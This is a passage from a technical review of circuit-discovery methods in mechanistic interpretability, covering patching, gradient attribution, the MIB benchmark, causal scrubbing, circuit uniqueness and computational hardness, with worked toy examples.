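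One can also copy a clean activation into the corrupted run. The two directions can disagree when a network has redundant units. Suppose an output is the larger of two units' activations, both of which are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either unit in the clean run leaves the output unchanged, because the other is still 1, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither unit matters. But copying either unit's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the full output.

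### Path patching

Path patching changes what one later unit receives from a given unit, whereas ordinary patching changes what all later units receive from it. To test the connection from u to v in a transformer, one subtracts u's clean output from the residual stream that v reads and adds u's corrupted output. All other components read the stream without this edit, and v and everything downstream of it run as usual. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the method as resample ablation applied to connections.

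In the four-unit network, with a = 2 as the clean input and a = 0 as the corrupted one, patching a lowers D by 6. Path patching separates this change into a fall of 12 through B and a rise of 6 through C.

The methods differ greatly in cost, which researchers count in forward passes (complete runs of the network from input to output).

| Method | What it measures | Forward passes per example |
|---|---|---|
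| Zero ablation | the effect of removing a unit's whole contribution | one per unit |
| Mean ablation | the effect of removing a unit's variation between inputs | one per unit, once the means are known |
| Resample ablation | the effect of giving a unit an unrelated natural value | one per unit and draw |
| Activation patching | how much of the difference between two prompts passes through a unit | one per unit |
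| Path patching | how much of that difference passes along one connection | one per connection |

All of these methods also need an ordinary run for comparison, and patching needs a run on the corrupted prompt. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so patching each of them takes 156 passes per pair of prompts. These components, the input and the output have 11,611 connections between them, or 32,491 counting the three kinds of input to an attention head separately. Path patching each connection with 100 pairs of prompts takes over a million passes, even though GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of connections in large models in the billions.

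### Compensation by later layers

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model, later layers made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, and others have since called it self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so amplifies what is left when a component is removed. A small number of neurons in late layers accounted for some of the rest. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

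Both names suggest that the network reacts to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does nothing new. In their view, the components that appear to compensate were already counteracting the removed one in the intact model, and the ablation only removes what they were counteracting. In the four-unit network, C is such a component, because it subtracts from D at a = 2 and stops doing so when a drops to 0.

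To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the difference between the answers. They then set the core to a series of values and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the right answer at each one. To compare values across statements, they placed them on a common scale. If a unit has activation a on a statement, a′ on its partner, and midpoint m between the two, a replacement value v has the dose

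λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint between them, which no longer distinguishes true from false.

The usual ablations look arbitrary on this scale. If the core is at 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the partner's value. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but it can be far off for a single pair. If the mean is 2 and a pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, setting the first activation to the mean gives a dose of −5.

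Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of backup components followed roughly straight lines between doses of 1 and −1. If these components switched on only after damage, their contributions would stay flat as the dose fell and then rise. Of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, which they call counterweights, the contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. For example, a neuron in the last layers of Gemma-2-9B had a contribution of −2.1 in the intact model and +3.9 at strong doses. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

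This is good evidence that self-repair needs no special mechanism, although most of it comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the directions studied all had a visible link to words for truth or falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights, by comparing the direction the core writes with the direction the later neuron reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This is encouraging for reading influence from weights, but the same comparison predicted the neurons' ordinary contributions about as well, so it does not specifically indicate compensation.

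Layers can also partly cancel each other's outputs when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two outputs have equal length, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first has written. The pattern was absent early in the training of one model, OLMo 7B, but had appeared by the time training was 21% complete. It did not occur in GPT-2, which is a reason for caution about applying ablation results from GPT-2 to newer models.

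Edin and colleagues identified a further source of compensation in attention. A softmax function turns a head's scores for the positions into weights that sum to 1. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, the softmax gives all the weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Only removing both scores changes it. Edin and colleagues compare this to Pearl's example of a firing squad, where holding back just one of the two soldiers would not save the prisoner. They found cases like this in every input to the models they studied, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

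Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports it in an image model, where it depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that in models for tabular data, skipping a layer sharply worsened the prediction read out immediately afterwards but barely changed the final one. In one of these models, TabPFN 2.5, later layers usually did not compensate for damage to the early layers.

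A small effect in a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Removing components together would catch many of the important ones that single ablations miss, but GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads to test, and larger groups are far more numerous.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with a single calculation. Multiplying the gradient of the metric by the size of the actual change gives an estimate of the effect. For the connection from u to v, the estimate, called edge attribution patching or EAP, is

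effect of u → v ≈ (a_u − a_u′) · ∂m/∂h_v

Here a_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, a_u′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and h_v is the input to v. If these are vectors, the dot stands for a dot product. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. GPT-2 Small therefore needs three passes for each pair of prompts, regardless of the number of connections.

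The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the value moves from clean to corrupted. In the four-unit network it doesn't. With a = 2 and a′ = 0, the estimate for a as a whole is 2 × 0 = 0, but the true effect is 6. For the separate connections, the first factor in the formula is 6, because a's contribution to the sums of both B and C falls from 6 to 0.

| Connection | True effect | Gradient at a = 2 | Average gradient from a = 0 to a = 2 |
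|---|---|---|---|
| a → B | 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| a → C | −6 | 6 × (−2) = −12 | 6 × (−1) = −6 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The whole error is in the connection to C, which turns off on the way.

Averaging the gradient between the two inputs corrects this. C is on for half the way, so its average gradient is −1 instead of −2. For a as a whole, the slope is 6 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 2. The average is therefore 3, and 2 × 3 gives the true effect of 6. This method applies integrated gradients to patching, and its version for connections is called EAP-IG.

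In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points rather than the whole range. Mueller and colleagues use five. At the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes in the example are 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 4.8, which is much better than 0 but still a fifth too low.

EAP-IG has two variants. One moves the model's input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the gradients at v, so the computation grows with the number of steps. The other moves the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Neither variant is exact for every connection. When the input moves in equal steps, an activation deep in the network may barely change at first and then jump, so the average gives too much weight to some parts of the activation's range and too little to others. Both variants also score each connection separately,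 so they miss backup components for the same reason that single patches do.

### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Some errors in the gradient estimate are predictable enough to correct without extra passes. Edin and colleagues give the example of attention multiplying a query by a key. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, then at X = 3 their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the estimated effect is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect, because the estimate counts X once for the query and once for the key. Dividing the gradient by two removes the error.

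Relevance patching, or RelP, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, makes several changes of this kind. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among the units of each layer and passes the shares backwards. For a transformer, the main rules are:

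- Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- An attention head takes a weighted mixture of values from other positions. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- A smooth nonlinearity such as GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- Where two quantities that depend on the input multiply each other in a gated MLP block, RelP halves the result.

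Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with the true effects, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Across eight models, relevance patching improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

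These rules would not help with the four-unit network. For a plain linear layer, the simplest rule in RelP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and holding a ReLU's on/off factor constant gives its ordinary gradient, so the estimate at a = 2 is again 0. RelP helps with normalisation, gating and smooth nonlinearities, but it doesn't detect that a unit will switch off on the way to the corrupted value.

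Holding attention weights constant also has a price, because a component can affect the output by changing where a head attends, and the rule discards this influence. Edin and colleagues therefore keep it, with an adjustment. For a head with weights s₁, s₂ and so on, the gradient of the output in the score of position j is

s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where g_k is the gradient in the weight of position k. If the positions with large weights hold the same information, their gradients are equal and the differences vanish. Only positions with tiny weights remain in the sum, so the gradient is close to zero for exactly those scores that matter most. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the weights in the backward pass with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more equal. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, for example, become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 at a temperature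 of 2. The third position, which holds different information, then counts for more and the gradient no longer vanishes.

GIM also freezes the normalisation and divides the gradients of products by two. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and tested the method on a related task, finding the words that matter for an answer. Removing the softmax change usually made the least difference. On one set of yes/no questions, the score for Gemma-2 2B fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and to 0.09 without the division. Edin and colleagues concede that the division is crude, since a component may affect the query much more than the key. They also concede that the softmax change assumes all interacting scores move together, which may not be true of a given intervention.

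### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested each new method on tasks and metrics of their own choosing. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, provides shared tasks and metrics. It has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. An analysis makes sense only if the model can do the task, so MIB uses GPT-2 Small only for IOI, where its accuracy is 92%; on the other tasks it is at most 10%. All replacement values come from fixed pairs of prompts.

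A method ranks the connections of a model, and the benchmark keeps a growing share of them, from 0.1% to 100%. It patches all the others with their values on the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A circuit with f = 0 recovers nothing, and one with f = 1 matches the full model's preference for the right answer. Two scores summarise f over all circuit sizes. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

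CPR and CMD differ in how they treat parts that work against the right answer. For example, a, B and D form a circuit of the four-unit network that leaves out C. With a = 2 and a′ = 0, leaving out C raises D from 6 to 12, so f = 2. The circuit scores well on CPR because every part of it promotes a high output, but badly on CMD because it is as far from the full network as a circuit that recovers nothing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm.

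The table shows the average CPR that Edin and colleagues report over eleven combinations of task and model, and the CMD for three of those combinations.

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: hard ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
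| EAP-IG, steps in activations | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| EAP-IG, steps in inputs | 1.56 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of connections | too slow for most models | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |

Integrated gradients with steps in the inputs did best on average, though plain EAP was slightly better on the hard science questions. Information flow routes rank connections by how similar one component's output is to another's input, without any intervention. They did little better than chance in several cases. A method that learns which connections to remove was competitive but used too much memory for the larger models. Rankings of whole components did poorly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections.

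Exact patching did worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures what EAP only estimates. On a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, its ranking of the connections scored 0.28, where 1 is perfect, while a random ranking scored 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because they could only run it on fewer examples. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as the benchmark does.

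The source of the replacement values also made a large difference. The CMD of EAP for IOI in GPT-2 Small rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when mean values replaced values from the corrupted prompt. This is weaker evidence for patching from corrupted prompts than it seems, because the benchmark also evaluates circuits by patching from those prompts, which gives an advantage to methods that use them.

Several methods have since improved on these results. GIM raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13, which means that its circuits favor the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model does. It beat EAP-IG with steps in the inputs on all eleven combinations, but was only about level with EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues think this is because GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which makes no difference to CMD because they rank connections for it by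 absolute value. GIM is therefore clearly better at finding what supports an answer, but not at reproducing what the model does. RelP may be the better choice for that purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested it with Llama 3.1 and obtained the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

The same broad ranking also appeared on a task outside the benchmark. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) examines how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranking connections was always better than ranking components, and EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons.

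In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid corrupted prompts, which take effort to write and affect which circuit researchers find. Their spectral method uses 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the weights and averages it over each example's paraphrases, so the effects of wording tend to cancel. For each layer's attention and MLP weights, it then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients. A head ranks high if its layer's gradients agree across examples and the head has a large share in the main directions.

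On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this method performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better. For IOI, all ten of its top-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, but EAP-IG did equally well. Zhang and colleagues report no scores on MIB, so their results don't show whether the method beats the best ones on that benchmark. The method also still relies partly on contrasts, because its loss compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one.

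The benchmark tests whether a method finds the connections a model uses for a task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not test explanations of what the parts do.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, does test explanations. The researcher states which variable each part of the circuit computes, such as whether a number is even. If that is all the part contributes, its activation on one even number should be interchangeable with its activation on any other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how the test applies this idea to every connection in the network:

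1. Choose an input and start from the output.
2. For each connection in the circuit, draw a random input on which the variable in question has the same value, and use the activation from that input.
3. Do the same for the connections that feed into this one, with new random inputs, and continue back to the start of the network.
4. For each connection outside the circuit, draw an input without any restriction.
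5. Compare the loss of the scrubbed network with the original loss.

A large rise in the loss means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. The usual test of a circuit disturbs only what lies outside the circuit, so it can't detect a wrong account of what happens inside.

The four-unit network shows how demanding this is. D is 6 for any a above 1, so one hypothesis is that B and C each convey only whether a exceeds 1. Patching a = 3 in place of a = 2 supports this, because D remains 6. Scrubbing, however, draws separate inputs for the two connections. If B receives a = 3 and C receives a = 2, then B = 9, C = 3 and D = 12. If they receive the opposite values, D = 0. The hypothesis predicts the output correctly but is wrong about the mechanism, which depends on B and C receiving the same number so that their excess cancels. Averaging the outputs would hide this error, because the four combinations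 of 2 and 3 give 6, 12, 0 and 6, which average 6. The loss must be computed on each input separately to reveal it.

A hypothesis can pass here by stating that B and C both convey the exact value of a, but it is then hardly simpler than the network itself. Realistic hypotheses have the same problem on a larger scale. The test scrambles all the omitted details at once, so many small omissions can add up to a large rise in the loss, but a hypothesis that includes every detail no longer explains much.

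The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Two routes through the network may share a component and still need different random inputs, so the test has to treat the network as a tree with a separate branch for each route. The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP blocks in sequence, and a signal can pass through or skip each of them, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes even before counting attention heads separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) judges the method impractical for hypotheses of even moderate complexity. The paper's own algorithm, ACDC, applies the same criterion to a much smaller class of hypotheses, which state only whether a connection matters. It removes a connection if the result is not much worse without it, so each test is quick, but there are still many connections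 to test.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary circuit tests, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three formal tests. It is less strict than a test that checks the hypothesis one step at a time, and much less strict than full causal abstraction. Scrubbing checks that changes have no effect where none is expected, and causal abstraction also requires other changes to have the expected effect. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds 17 and 25. If certain features represent the carried 1, then replacing them with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

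## Whether a traced circuit is unique, stable and specific

A circuit that reproduces a network's answers may still explain little about the task. If the same parts appear for every task, the circuit only identifies what the network always needs. If different parts appear for every sentence, it describes only individual examples. If many other circuits work equally well, it is unclear why the one a method returned should be preferred. The usual tests check whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, and they can miss all three problems.

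### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the first two problems in five language models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. For each task, they took 1,000 examples, scored every part of the model on each example, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was made up of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), which number between 234 and 1,188 per model, and once with single MLP neurons, which number between 229,000 and 350,000.

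A task's circuit is consistent if it contains most of each example's circuit. It is specific if removing it harms that task more than removing the other tasks' circuits does.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

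Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent.

Most of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that EAP-IG finds. These models have 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% circuit has about 23 components, so two circuits drawn almost entirely from those 26 blocks must share most of them. The circuits therefore lack specificity partly because the components are so large. Leaving the shared components out of the circuits did not usually make them more specific, because removing the components unique to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing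 them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

A figure of 3.9% makes the neuron circuits look more chaotic than they are. In a model with 229,000 neurons, it corresponds to about 900 neurons that an example's circuit shares with the task's circuit. Removing the task's circuit also reduces accuracy far more than removing the same number of random neurons. For IOI, however, removing the neuron circuit had no effect, probably because models do this task mainly with attention heads.

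Changing the attribution method may also alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number of parts that occur in either. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit has 20 parts, an overlap of 0.23 means 7 or 8 shared parts, and 0.56 means about 14.

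Low specificity may reflect how models work rather than a failure of the methods. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general operations, such as retrieving information from earlier in the text, and use them for many tasks. Merullo and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2024 after finding that 78% of the attention heads in a circuit for IOI also served a task about coloured objects. But overlap alone is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, since even the circuits for addition and science questions overlap. The shared components may be needed to process any text.

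### Circuits made of neurons

The inconsistency of neuron circuits seems to conflict with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reports that about 200 MLP neurons are enough for a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B. The task is to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers" ("like", not "likes"). The experiment used four sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Setting all other MLP neurons to their mean activations hardly changed the model's preference for the right verb, while setting only the circuit's neurons to their means removed nearly all of it.

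Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because those comparisons used the outputs of MLP blocks, which have no privileged basis. Using the activations inside the blocks made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP then made neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from features learned by a separate network.

Both results can be true. The grammatical task has rigid sentence patterns, and the experiment ranks neurons by average importance over all sentences. Li and Subramani instead compare circuits for single examples, and even their smallest circuits contain 1% of the neurons, which is more than 2,000. Most of those neurons may have weak effects and change rank from one example to the next, while a much smaller group stays the same. This is only a possible explanation, because a small average circuit does not show that each sentence uses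 the same neurons.

The circuits are also less sparse in their connections than in their units. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. That is too many to read one at a time, even though selecting those neurons already excludes most of the network.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did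 not alter it. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These results are strong evidence that some neurons have a recognisable role, but they show little about the other 234 because the researchers selected the 23 by hand.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how easily several circuits can fit. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

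v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is the XOR of all six parts. Equal parts cancel, so the output is always x₂. If removing a part means setting it to 0, then 16 of the 64 possible subsets compute x₂ correctly on every input. Five of the 16 contain no smaller subset that also works: v₁ alone, and the four pairs made of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs work because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

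More than one circuit can explain the same trained network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of very small networks. Several different circuits passed the field's criteria, and so did several interpretations of what the parts compute. Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C the model has to predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition with tokens from all bands. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, three times for each condition and model, and obtained 75 circuits.

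ACDC found different connections for different bands and larger circuits for rare tokens, which made the circuits seem specialised. But connections that it found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Repeated runs on the same band returned different circuits that worked equally well.

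Redundancy can produce this result. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can delete one but then has to keep the other. A slight difference in the inputs may change which one it keeps, even though the network is the same.

The tests might also have been too weak to find real specialisation. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their procedure correctly detected that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In the copying experiment, the smallest accuracy advantage it could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model, so smaller advantages remain possible. They also did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

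When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in it, including those that the discovery method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score may therefore reflect a much larger circuit than the one the researchers report.

### Networks with equal accuracy and different circuits

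Search methods can miss circuits, so disagreement between their results may come from the search. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing every possible subset in small cases. They trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

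They then patched each subset of hidden units with its activations from a second string and ran the network on the remaining input. A trial succeeded if the network's output was the correct answer for the second string.

The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest subset that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

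He and colleagues ran a similar test on IOI with GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in random seed. They picked the 14 most influential attention heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 Small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. In each of those five models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs among all 144 heads was sufficient. The smallest circuit can therefore be unique, at least under this definition. These circuits are far smaller than the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand, because the test identifies only heads that carry the answer at the last position, while the rest of the model runs as usual.

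The choice of threshold also affects circuit size. When He and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. In one model, the circuit size at 95% rose from two to three and fell back during the second half of training. If a subset's success rate moves slightly across the threshold, the reported size changes by a whole head, even if the network has barely changed.

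Sampling error makes this worse. When the best subset's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, researchers who compared the measured rate with the threshold would have accepted a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts per subset, and 16% of the time with 2,000. He and colleagues instead collect evidence until the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 5%. The number of interventions this takes grows with the inverse square of the distance between the circuit's success rate and the threshold. With a 90% threshold, testing a circuit that succeeds 91% of the time takes about four times as many interventions as testing one that succeeds 92% of the time.

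They applied this method to seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most k heads was sufficient. Finding one such set is enough to confirm a claim. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes much more computation, because every smaller set must be ruled out. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. For recalling a country's capital, the smallest circuit had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

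### How hard the search is

Testing every subset soon becomes impossible as the subsets get larger. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form about 490,000 groups of three and about 770 trillion groups of ten. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) investigated whether a better algorithm could avoid such a search in multilayer perceptrons. Most of their results are negative.

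Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output on one given input is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Checking a candidate takes a single forward pass, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the smallest circuit that works on every input is probably harder still, because even checking a candidate requires searching the inputs for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues classify this problem as Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which reflects the nested searches over circuits and inputs. Many such circuit-finding problems stay intractable even when features such as the network's depth are small, and when an approximate answer is good enough.

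They also found that some weaker goals are feasible. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one part that it cannot lose. To find one for a single input, a researcher can list the network's units in any order. The full list works and the empty list does not, so there must be a length at which removing the last unit makes the list stop working. The researcher finds this length by testing the first half of the list, then trying shorter lists if it works and longer ones if it does not. Each test halves the range, so a network with a million units needs only about 20 tests. The resulting circuit is guaranteed to contain one essential unit, but all the others might be superfluous.

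Worst-case hardness results of this type imply that no algorithm is fast on every possible network, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They don't imply that trained networks are among the difficult ones, or that current methods return bad circuits. He and colleagues found the exact minimum in several language models because it happened to be only two or three heads. The results do rule out a general guarantee that a fast method will return the smallest circuit. Such a method may succeed in a thousand cases and fail in the next, and its user would usually have no quick way to notice.

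Sparse connections do not remove the worst case either. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) analyses how hard it is to find the neurons a biological circuit needs for a behaviour. Its proof places the problem in a class believed to be even harder, and it applies even if every neuron has only a few connections. The proof does not carry over to feedforward networks, because the difficulty comes from simulating the circuit, and simulating a feedforward network takes only one pass.

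### Circuits with proofs

Most circuit tests use a finite set of inputs, and a circuit that agrees with the network on all of them may disagree on a nearly identical input. Hadad and colleagues rule this out with neural network verifiers, programs that calculate bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and use the verifier to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance over that region. Their algorithm goes through the parts one by one and removes each only if the check still succeeds without it.

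They tested this on four image datasets. The parts were neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters for the other three. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm but replaced the proof with a check on sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled check | Share of these circuits that hold throughout the region | Circuit size, proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
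| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits from the sampled check failed somewhere in the region, and adding a few parts prevented this. The proofs took thousands of times longer than the sampled check, which took less than a second, and they cover only small neighbourhoods of the chosen images. The networks come from an annual competition for verifiers and are far smaller than current language models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

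They distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which the XOR network illustrates.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is indispensable | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any one or more parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
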